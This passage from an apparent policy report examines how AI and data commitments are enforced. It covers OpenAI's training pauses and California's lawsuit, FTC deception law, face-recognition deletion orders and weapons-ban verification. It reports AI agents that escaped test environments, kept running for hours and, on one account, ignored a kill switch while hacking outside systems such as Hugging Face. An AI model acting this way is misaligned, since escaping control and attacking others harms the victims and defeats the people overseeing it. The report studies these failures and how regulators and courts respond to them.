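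In the same month, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments and tighter controls on agents. It also said it was investing "significantly more" to intervene faster when models misbehaved (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

The escape of 20 September happened about three weeks after the large run restarted, though no one outside OpenAI is known to have confirmed whether it involved the same run. California alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* gives a somewhat different account, in which the agent failed to respond to a "kill switch". On either account, OpenAI had become much better at detecting escapes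 since July but was not yet good at stopping them.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and, by 25 September, had announced a wider pause. The company said it was pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means letting it operate other software, such as a browser. The Associated Press linked the pause to the agents' visits to American government websites rather than to the escape of 20 September.

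This was much broader than the August pause because it covered testing and inference as well as training, but its scope is unclear. "With tool-use" might limit all three activities or only inference. If it limits all three, OpenAI could have kept training a model on text alone. The phrase "most capable models" also doesn't specify which models are excluded, so a company could reclassify a model that falls near the line.

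OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This is a better condition than a date, which could arrive without anyone having fixed anything. But only OpenAI can judge whether it is confident, and if it had felt confident the next morning, it could have restarted training without breaking its promise.

It is not publicly clear whether the September pause has ended. In its November statements on the lawsuit, OpenAI described stronger safeguards but did not mention training. No outsider is known to have had the job of confirming either pause. An evaluator with the access that METR has at Anthropic could have checked which training runs were active, which is far easier than judging whether a model is safe.

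The pauses probably put OpenAI at a considerable disadvantage, since its rivals could keep working. This makes them better evidence of its intentions than a press statement. But they gave nobody outside the company a commitment to enforce.

### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September. At the end of that month, he subpoenaed OpenAI for information about the attack and other incidents. In his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he argued that developers have a duty to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks during testing as well as after release.

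His November suit names OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI Foundation, and "Does 1–100", placeholders for parties the state may identify later. It names no executive or engineer. An earlier Florida suit about the safety of ChatGPT names both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

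The first of California's two claims is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of testing done unsafely. OpenAI could reply that most internet users have not been harmed. That may be why the state emphasizes the 80-plus incidents and the September escape. A court has more reason to order a company to end a continuing danger than to act on one attack that has ended.

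Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the state, the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered the subpoenas with only some public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The state also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If true, this is especially damaging to enforcement in California, because SB 53 relies heavily on employees to report violations.

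A company under investigation may have lawful reasons to withhold documents, such as legal privilege, and publishing details of a security flaw can help an attacker. But these reasons do not easily explain refusing to give a regulator a confidential list of incidents. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI obstructed the investigation or on the other allegations.

### What the state could win

California is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the nuisance, return any money or property it acquired through unfair competition, and surrender any profits from that competition. The orders would require monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

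The penalty could be tiny. If the court found one violation for each of 80 incidents and held both named defendants liable, they would owe

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

Based on its reported revenue, OpenAI takes in that much in about three minutes. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction, the penalty would be $88 million, or about eleven hours of revenue. If it counted each misled customer, the maximum for a million customers would be $5 billion.

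The orders may well matter more than the fine, because they could turn OpenAI's descriptions of its own precautions into duties that a judge can enforce. For that, they would have to be specific. An order to use "adequate monitoring" would be as vague as the original assurances. If the order were instead to stop any training run within ten minutes of a detected escape, an inspector could check whether OpenAI had complied.

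Someone would also have to check compliance. Tom's Hardware reported that Florida has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it. The injunction would burden the company much more than a fine, but it would provide the outside monitor that OpenAI's pauses lacked.

### Why the state used general laws

On its cover page, the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of California's Civil Code on public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, and neither of its two claims is brought under that act. The state might still use a violation of SB 53 to support its Unfair Competition Law claim, because that law covers "unlawful" practices, which courts can take to include breaches of other statutes.

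SB 53's maximum fine is 400 times the penalty Bonta is seeking, but the act's enforcement clause does not mention the court orders he wants. The act's reporting duty is also narrow and poorly suited to a break-in that exposed five datasets. A claim that OpenAI had broken its framework would have started with the dispute over which document was the framework.

The general laws avoid that argument. *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* had already warned companies that legislators deliberately wrote the Unfair Competition Law broadly. Such a law can cover conduct that nobody foresaw, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. Hacking statutes are harder to use here because they generally require knowledge or intent, and OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack anyone.

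Breadth also has a drawback. No legislature has decided how secure a sandbox must be, so a judge may have to decide after the event. A developer might reasonably complain that it could not have known the standard beforehand. This complaint is stronger against the nuisance claim than against the deception claim, because a company does not need a technical standard to know whether its own statements are true.

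Other states have cited consumer law too. After the attack, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding information and asserting that the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### The agreement of 2025

California already had a binding agreement with OpenAI about safety. OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory, and in 2025 it wanted to restructure as a for-profit business. The attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have complicated or perhaps blocked the plan.

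In September 2025, after reports linking ChatGPT to several deaths, the two officials used that power to raise safety concerns, writing that OpenAI and its industry were "not where they need to be", according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). Bonta told the newspaper he would let OpenAI decide how to make its product safer, because he was interested in the outcome.

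Bonta later allowed the restructuring under a memorandum that committed OpenAI to security measures. One was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The memorandum was an agreement with a state official, so OpenAI could not rewrite it on its own, as a company can with its safety framework.

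Yet neither of the two claims in the November suit is for breach of the memorandum. A likely reason is that a promise to have a committee review models does little to define how good the review must be, so OpenAI could have kept the promise and still missed an escape.

The attorney general also lost most of his leverage when he approved the restructuring. Blocking it would have cost OpenAI far more than any fine discussed here, so he could have asked for outside inspection of the company's test environments or a duty to report every escape. The Economic Security Project, a campaign group, has urged him to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and to examine whether the company is keeping its commitments. Doing this before the sale makes sense, because new shareholders would give both the company and the state more reason to leave the structure alone.

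### OpenAI's reply

On the day Bonta filed the suit, OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that since the Hugging Face incident the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned model activity. According to The Vanguard USA, he said it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent report it had commissioned, notified the organisations affected, and strengthened safeguards across its research systems. He told the Associated Press that it had also created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals.

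Pusateri objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office to share information and promote strong, practical safety standards for the whole industry.

OpenAI's complaint that it has been singled out has some basis. NPR noted that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they should not have. But Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. And if every major laboratory knew about the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to deny that the July attack was foreseeable, which is central to the state's case. Other companies' behaviour also has little bearing on whether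 OpenAI described its own tests truthfully.

The claim of transparency is partly right. OpenAI published much more about the July attack than the law clearly required, and the state relies on some of those disclosures as evidence. But Pusateri's statement did not explain the gap between the 27 incidents made public and the more than 80 reported to the state.

### When a safety statement is deceptive

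The FTC is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, an official confirmed on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the incident cannot have prompted it. The inquiry gives the FTC a chance to compare what the companies told customers with what their internal records show, though it is not an accusation.

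The Halden example shows how that comparison becomes a case. Halden advertises its model H-4 to hospitals with the sentence "Our engineers watch every test around the clock," but nobody watches between midnight and six. One night H-4 escapes and breaks into a university's computers.

The FTC would first need a claim that somebody can show to be false. Halden's sentence qualifies because staff records would show whether it is true, but "We take safety seriously" probably would not qualify. A promise about the future is harder to challenge than a description of current practice, since a company may sincerely intend to do something and then fail.

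The statement must also be likely to mislead a customer who reads it reasonably, which it can do by leaving out an important fact. If Halden shortened it to "Our engineers watch our tests", which is true during the day, it would still be misleading if most readers would assume that somebody was there at night.

Finally, the falsehood must be material, which means likely to affect a customer's decision. A hospital that connects H-4 to its records has good reason to care whether Halden can control the model, though a student who uses it to correct essays may not. The FTC does not have to prove that any customer read the statement and bought the product because of it, and neither does California's attorney general under the Unfair Competition Law. A private customer suing under the same law generally has to show that they relied on the statement and lost money or property.

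The university is in a more awkward position because it never bought anything from Halden and may never have read its advertising, so H-4 harmed someone other than the people Halden misled. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July. In Florida's case over ChatGPT, by contrast, the state alleges that ChatGPT harmed users after OpenAI falsely assured them it was safe. California's nuisance claim helps fill the gap for bystanders because it protects them whether or not anyone believed OpenAI's assurances.

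Even a successful FTC case might not bring an immediate fine. For a first deception of this kind, the agency usually seeks an order, as it did with Everalbum, and penalties follow if the company violates the order.

### Whether this teaches companies to promise less

If false assurances lead to lawsuits, a cautious company may stop giving them. This objection resembles the one against SB 53, but here it applies even to blog posts and interview answers. OpenAI's lawyers could now reasonably advise the company to delete every sentence about how closely it watches its tests.

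Saying nothing about safety would protect OpenAI from only part of California's case, because the state could still bring the nuisance claim. A silent company would also lose sales, since a bank or hospital will want to know how a supplier controls a model before connecting it to sensitive systems. And large developers can't stay completely silent, because SB 53 requires them to publish a framework that covers the risks of using models internally.

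A company can also protect itself by being accurate. Halden could write that engineers watch its tests from six until midnight, that an automatic alarm covers the remaining hours, and that the alarm failed twice last year. This sounds worse than the original false claim of constant oversight, but a hospital could use it to compare Halden with its competitors. The public would clearly gain from the change, even though the company would be promising less.

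The objection has more force against ambitious promises. If a developer sincerely promises to stop every escaped agent within five minutes and once takes ten, critics can quote a precise promise against it, which they could not do to a rival that promised only a "prompt response". A single honest failure does not make the original promise deceptive, but the company may have to go through an expensive investigation to establish that. Regulators could reduce the problem by being far more lenient when a company reports a missed target at once than when it conceals one.

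The court's choice of what to penalise could also affect how developers report incidents. Penalising OpenAI for each misleading statement would give other developers a reason to check what they publish, but penalising it for each loss of control that it counted and reported itself would give them a reason to stop counting such incidents.

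## Face recognition retired by choice, by order and by ban

Companies and regulators have also tried to end an AI capability, most often face recognition. Meta chose to shut down Facebook's system in 2021. The FTC ordered Everalbum and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete theirs, and the European Union banned a common way of building such systems.

A face-recognition system needs photos, a model and templates. The model turns a photo of a face into a template, a list of numbers also known as a face embedding or faceprint. To identify someone, the system makes a template from the new photo and looks for a stored one close to it. If f is the model, x the new photo and y a photo of a known person, the system reports a match when

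distance(f(x), f(y)) < t

The operator chooses the threshold t, and a higher t produces more matches, including more false ones. A company that deletes its templates can no longer identify anybody, but it can recompute the templates if it still has the photos and the model. If it deletes the model too, it has to train or buy another.

### What Meta deleted and what it kept

Jerome Pesenti, then Meta's vice-president for AI, announced in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (2021) that the company would shut down Facebook's face recognition system within weeks and delete more than a billion people's face templates. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in, and they would lose automatic tag suggestions and alerts when they appeared in other people's photos. The loss would be greater for blind users, because Facebook's automatic image descriptions would no longer name the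 people in a picture.

Pesenti gave growing public concern and the lack of clear rules as reasons. Meta also had legal reasons to stop. According to *Facebook Doesn't See Your Face*, a newsletter article on the shutdown, Meta had agreed to pay $650 million to settle claims that tagging people without consent broke an Illinois law, and the FTC had restricted its use of face recognition in 2019.

Tech Brew (2021) noted that Meta was keeping its DeepFace algorithm and that the announcement covered Facebook, while Meta was already experimenting with biometrics in its virtual-reality products. For this reason, Ari Waldman, a professor of law and computer science quoted by Northeastern University, called the announcement "yet another example of Facebook misdirection".

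Meta also still had its users' photos, many with names attached. Suppose it wanted a billion templates back and needed ten photos for each. If one processor handles 1,000 photos a second (an invented figure), then 1,000 processors would need

10¹⁰ ÷ (10³ × 10³) = 10⁴ seconds

or a little under three hours. So the deletion protected people against a thief who might steal the templates, and against casual use inside the company, but it did little to stop Meta from changing its mind.

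"Misdirection" is still too harsh, because Pesenti said openly that Meta would move away from "broad identification" but keep working on face recognition for unlocking accounts, verifying identity and preventing fraud. Users could see that the tag suggestions had stopped, but not whether the templates had been deleted. Pesenti named no outside body that would check the deletion, and nobody is known to have published an independent confirmation. If Meta had lied about it and the FTC had found out, the FTC could have treated the announcement as a deceptive statement.

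### How face recognition returned to Meta

In October 2024 Meta began testing face recognition to detect scam advertisements that use a celebrity's picture. If Meta's systems flag an advertisement as a possible scam of this kind, they compare the face in it with the celebrity's profile pictures (Meta, *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams*, 2024). The company also began letting people who had lost access to an account prove their identity with a video selfie. It says it deletes the face data from each comparison immediately.

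Both uses spread to Britain, the European Union and South Korea in 2025. Meta said that nearly 500,000 public figures had the protection by September, and that in testing it had more than doubled the number of celebrity scam advertisements the company could detect and remove. The new uses fit the exceptions Pesenti had listed, so Meta broke no promise by introducing them.

A planned feature for Meta's smart glasses is much harder to reconcile with the 2021 announcement. Meta was developing a tool called Name Tag that would identify people the wearer was looking at, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026). An internal document from May 2025 proposed launching it during a "dynamic political environment" when civil society groups would be busy with other concerns. Meta said it was still considering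 its options and would take a thoughtful approach if it released anything.

In June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that Meta had added code for much of the system to the glasses' companion app over several updates that year. More than 50 million phones had the app. Meta had never switched the feature on, but the code could turn faces captured by the glasses into templates and compare them with a database on the user's phone. It could also crop and store faces it didn't recognise.

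Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company could not answer questions about how the facial recognition feature would work because "the feature does not exist". The next day Meta released an update that removed nearly all of the feature's code from its smart glasses app, WIRED found. Meta denied that the timing was related (Constantin, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, 2026). Stone described the feature as exploratory (Ars Technica, *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code*, 2026).

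Pesenti had left room for something like this in 2021, when he wrote that Meta would explore face recognition that runs on a person's own device, including on "future computing platforms". But he also promised that the company would be public about the intended use of any such technology and how people could control it. Distributing the code without announcing it is hard to reconcile with that promise. Meta can reply that an inactive feature has no use to disclose, and nobody could rule on that argument because the promise had no monitor or judge.

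Meta says the glasses' AI features do not currently use face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters*. Meta has not publicly ruled out Name Tag. Outsiders found the code in June because it was on phones they could examine, and they could not have found it if it had been on Meta's servers.

### What Everalbum had to delete

Meta decided for itself which parts of its system to delete, but the FTC ordered Everalbum to delete the models, the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts, and the face embeddings of users who had not expressly agreed to them.

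The order required Everalbum to delete even models that were only partly based on users' data. It covers anything "developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from the app's users, as quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2021). According to the FTC, Everalbum had mixed its users' faces with public datasets. Without the words "in part", the company could have argued that the order did not cover a model trained mostly on public images.

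The FTC had seldom ordered a company to delete algorithms. In the statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum, Rohit Chopra wrote that its commissioners had previously let companies that broke data-protection law keep algorithms built on the data. A 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, had also required it to delete algorithms, but the company was already bankrupt.

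The ninety-day deadline for deleting the models may have had little effect on Everalbum. The company, which had renamed itself Paravision, said it had closed the photo app in August 2020 and, a month later, released a new face-recognition model that used none of the app users' data. If so, it had replaced the forbidden models months before the FTC announced the settlement.

Everalbum had to send the FTC a compliance report after one year. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that, after a request from the World Privacy Forum, the agency promised to make the report public. Publication lets former employees and customers dispute specific claims, though the company still writes the report.

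If a company violates an order like this one, the FTC can ask a court for a civil penalty. The maximum was $43,792 per violation when the order became final in 2021 and rose with inflation to $53,088 in 2025. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a company that kept a forbidden model for a year could owe

365 × $53,088 ≈ $19.4 million

With a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the expected penalty is about $1.9 million. A good commercial face-recognition model could easily be worth more than that. But a company earns little from a model it never uses, and if it does use the model, staff and customers might report it.

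### Proving that no copy survives

Suppose the FTC imposes Everalbum's terms on Halden, which trained a face model, F-1, on photos it had no right to use. Halden then adjusted F-1 for a customer to make F-2, and trained a smaller model, F-3, to imitate F-2's answers. It also used F-1 to remove blurred faces from a properly licensed set of photos, and trained F-4 on the result.

Halden first has to decide which models the order covers. It clearly covers F-1 and F-2, since both contain numbers learned from the forbidden photos. F-3 never processed those photos, but if the order did not cover it, any company could avoid such an order by distilling its model before deleting the original. F-4 is the hardest case because Halden used the forbidden data "in part" to develop it, yet it might have turned out almost the same without F-1. The Washington Legal Foundation asked how far the duty extends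 to derived models, and whether it destroys a company's intellectual property rights or only the means of exercising them.

Halden must then find the copies. An engineer can calculate a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, and search the company's servers for files with the same hash. This finds only exact copies. If somebody has rounded the model's numbers to save memory, the new file has a different hash but still recognises faces almost as well.

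An inspector could check a sample of the places where copies might be. Suppose Halden has 1,000 disks and the inspector searches 100 of them thoroughly. If one disk holds a copy, the inspector has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If ten disks do, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Sampling therefore works fairly well for exposing a careless company that left copies everywhere, but poorly for catching someone who deliberately hid one copy. It also cannot find a copy on a disk Halden left off the list or on a customer's computer.

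An inspector could also test the models Halden still uses. If one of them recognises the former users much more reliably than it recognises comparable strangers, it was probably trained on their photos. But the inspector needs some of those photos for the test, and the order requires Halden to destroy them. A regulator could keep a small sample, though the people in it might reasonably object. The test also misses any copy that nobody is running.

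The remaining safeguard is the sworn statement, but a manager who has never heard of an old backup can wrongly swear that every copy is gone without committing perjury, which requires a statement the signer knows or believes to be false. The FTC could make the statement more useful by asking for details that investigators can check, such as the name of each model, the storage searched, the staff questioned and the backups destroyed.

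Deletion is easier to prove if a company prepares for it. From the first day of training, Halden could encrypt every copy of F-1 with a key held in a secure device, and log each time anybody unlocked the model. Destroying the key in front of an inspector would then make all the encrypted copies useless. This wouldn't work if somebody had saved an unencrypted copy, but the log would record who could have done so.

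### Rite Aid and later orders

In its December 2023 case against Rite Aid, the FTC added a ban on using face recognition. It alleged that the chain had used the technology in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, which led staff to follow, search or publicly accuse people who had done nothing wrong, including an 11-year-old girl. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid said that it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations, that they concerned a pilot programme in a limited number of shops, and that it had stopped using the technology before the investigation began.

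The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance in its shops and online for five years. Within 45 days, the company had to delete the photos and videos from the old system, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them, and confirm this to the FTC in writing. It also had to identify the other companies that had received the material, tell them to delete it and ask for written confirmation. This went further than requiring Rite Aid to delete only its own copies, although a recipient that ignored the request would not have violated the order.

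Rite Aid's chief executive had to certify each year that the company was complying with the FTC's order. The chief executive was therefore personally answerable for the accuracy of that statement, but not for the false matches. Rite Aid was already bankrupt, and the FTC did not fine it. The company closed its last shops in October 2025, before the five-year ban ended.

The FTC has also required model deletion outside face recognition. In 2022 it required the diet company WW to destroy algorithms derived from data it had allegedly collected illegally from children, and to pay $1.5 million. In 2023 it required the doorbell-camera company Ring to delete models and algorithms derived from videos that its staff allegedly had no right to review, and to pay $5.8 million.

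### What the European Union prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies to everyone within the Act's reach, including companies that no regulator has investigated. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that:

- manipulate people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, or exploit their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- score people on their behaviour or personality, when the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
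- predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- build or expand face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping, which means collecting face images from the internet or security cameras indiscriminately;
- infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- use biometric data to infer characteristics such as a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation;
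- identify people in public places in real time for the police, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

From 2 December 2026 an amendment also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Public pressure for the amendment grew after users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made large numbers of sexualised images of real people. A regulator can often detect a violation of the new bans by trying the product, although only authorised testers could safely check for child abuse imagery, because possessing it is a crime. A scraped database, by contrast, may leave no trace on the scraper's public website.

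The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. The 7 per cent rate is more than twice the 3 per cent that the Commission can demand from developers of general-purpose models. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

National authorities enforce most of Article 5. Member states had to designate them by 2 August 2025, the day fines became available. Most of the 27 missed the deadline, and several still hadn't finished their arrangements in 2026. No authority is publicly known to have fined anyone under Article 5 by early December 2026. Some companies may have quietly dropped prohibited products, which would be a success for the ban, but nobody has a good count of how many did.

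The scraping clause leaves at least two gaps. It prohibits systems that create or expand a database but does not explicitly order anyone to delete an existing one. The Act also applies mainly to companies that supply or use AI in the European Union, or whose system's output people use there. An American company that scrapes Europeans' photos only for American police could argue that the Act does not cover it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older law, fills much of the second gap because it also covers foreign companies whose use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Europe.

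### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, has copied tens of billions of face images from websites and social media. A police officer can upload a photo of a stranger, and Clearview's search engine returns matching pictures with links to where they appeared. European regulators found that Clearview had no lawful basis for collecting the images and had not properly informed the people in them.

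| Country | Date | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million for not obeying the 2022 order |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The Dutch regulator threatened Clearview with a further €5.1 million in penalties if the violations continued. Clearview's fines total roughly €100 million, and it has ignored several of them, according to PPC Land. No regulator is known to have collected any of the money.

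A European authority can normally seize a bank account or a building when a company refuses to pay a fine. Clearview has no known assets in the European Union, so the regulator would need help from an American court. But most American states, including New York, recognise foreign money judgments under laws that exclude fines and other penalties. Monitors noticed the breach and judges ruled on it, but the chance of payment is close to zero, so larger fines would have had little more effect.

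The regulators had somewhat more success with Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden fined its own police about €250,000 for using the service unlawfully, and the police could not argue that they were based abroad. Clearview now says it has no customers in the EU. European regulation has probably restricted who uses the database without retiring it.

### Clearview's case on jurisdiction

Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying it had no place of business or customers in the EU and did nothing else that would bring it under the GDPR. It called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and unenforceable". But it did not formally object in the Netherlands, and the regulator said the company had therefore lost its right to appeal.

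Clearview appealed the British fine and won in October 2023. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's service was related to monitoring people's behaviour, but held that British data-protection law did not apply. All of Clearview's customers were foreign governments or their contractors, working on law enforcement and national security, and one state does not normally regulate how another polices its citizens.

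In October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed that ruling. It held that a private company does not escape the law just because it sells to foreign governments, and that Clearview could itself be monitoring behaviour by collecting and sorting the images. This seems the better view, because a British court can judge what Clearview did with photos of people in Britain without judging any foreign police investigation. The ruling established that the regulator had jurisdiction, but the case went back to the lower tribunal without settling whether Clearview must pay.

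In December 2024, a court in British Columbia also upheld an order requiring Clearview to stop collecting images of the province's residents and to delete those it had. Clearview objected that it could not tell from a picture where a person lives. The objection has some merit, since Clearview would have to collect more information about people to know whose images to delete. But the problem exists partly because Clearview collected everybody's face without asking, and if courts accepted the objection, a company could defeat any local deletion order by making its database large enough.

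American courts have had much more effect because Clearview cannot ignore them. In a 2022 settlement in Illinois, the company agreed not to sell access to its database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement, which gives people in the database a claim to 23 per cent of the company's value. At the $225 million valuation the parties used, that is

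0.23 × $225 million ≈ $52 million

Clearview did not have enough cash for a large payment. The arrangement gives the victims something, but it also means they receive more if Clearview's business grows.

### Proceedings against Clearview's managers

Since Clearview is out of their reach, European regulators and campaigners have turned to the people who run it. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said the regulator would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. He said directors are liable if they know the company is violating the GDPR, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so. After so many public decisions, Clearview's directors could hardly claim not to know what the regulators thought, though they could say they sincerely believed the regulators were wrong about jurisdiction. The Dutch regulator is not known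 to have fined any of them.

On 28 October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that the company and its executives could face personal liability, including jail time. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* explains that Article 84 of the GDPR leaves member states to set further penalties, and that Austria used it to create a criminal offence in section 63 of its Data Protection Act. The maximum sentence is one year in prison.

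A complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and there is no public report of charges. A breach of the GDPR would not be enough to convict a manager. Section 63 also requires an intention to make an unlawful profit or to harm someone, and it covers data that the accused obtained unlawfully. Clearview collected the photos to make money, so the argument would probably centre on whether the collection was unlawful under Austrian law and which managers chose to continue it. Clearview's founding chief executive stepped down in December 2024. His successors could say that they inherited the database, but they could not claim that they had to keep adding to it.

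Prosecutors would also need to bring the managers to Austria. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and American federal law has no close equivalent of section 63. But Austria could seek a European arrest warrant, which other EU countries would generally have to honour, so managers would risk arrest if they visited Paris or Rome. That risk would give them a reason to take the case seriously, which a fine on a company with nothing in Europe does not.

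## Biological and chemical weapons bans

States began promising each other to destroy whole classes of weapons long before the FTC ordered any company to delete a model, and they had the same difficulty proving that nothing was left. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 26 March 1975, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union and then Russia secretly violated it for seventeen years. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, has an international organisation that inspects members and supervises the destruction of their weapons, but Syria secretly violated it for eleven years.

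### A ban without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins for which they have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to spread them. The convention gave them nine months to destroy what they had or convert it to peaceful use. It has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

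A state that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including Russia (formerly the Soviet Union), can veto an investigation. The treaty sets no penalty. It requires each member to prohibit these weapons on its own territory, so a government that runs a secret programme would have to prosecute the programme's staff itself.

Britain's original draft provided for on-site verification. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the United States and the Soviet Union removed that provision and a ban on research when they negotiated the final wording.

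No state used the complaint procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of supporting weapons laboratories in Ukraine and asked the Council for an investigation. The United States and Ukraine denied the accusation, and only China voted with Russia.

### How the Soviet programme came to light

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its germ-weapons programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities under three ministries and Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organisation. At least seven plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of germs within a year of receiving the order.

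Outsiders got an early clue to the Soviet program in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, drifted over parts of the city and killed at least 64 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials doubted this but had no right to inspect the plant, and the military soon moved its production to Kazakhstan, as *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* recounts.

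Much stronger evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major research institute in the programme, defected to Britain. In March 1990 the American and British governments asked Moscow to end the programme, and they raised it as many as fifteen times over the next sixteen months. Politburo documents show that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about the programme while denying it to both governments. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, delivered one draft denial to the deputy foreign minister, who said he knew none of it was true.

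American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts had prepared the sites for the visit and continued to deny that the work was for weapons, but the experts left convinced that it was.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992 under American pressure. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but Leitenberg reports that he did neither. Alibek fled to the United States that year and, according to *Biohazard*, gave officials there their first comprehensive picture of Biopreparat's activities. In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to the American and British governments, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed in 2014, so outsiders could not tell whether the programme had ended.

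Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia suffered any penalty under the treaty. The American and British governments kept their first complaints private, probably because they wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and nuclear arms. The officers who ran the programme stayed in their posts, and Russia is not known to have prosecuted any of them. Outsiders gained access to the civilian sites mainly because American and European governments paid to convert the sites to other work.

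### Why the verification protocol failed

In 1995 members of the convention began negotiating an additional protocol that would have required them to declare certain facilities and accept visits from a new organisation. On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, rejected the draft and said that no amendment could make it acceptable.

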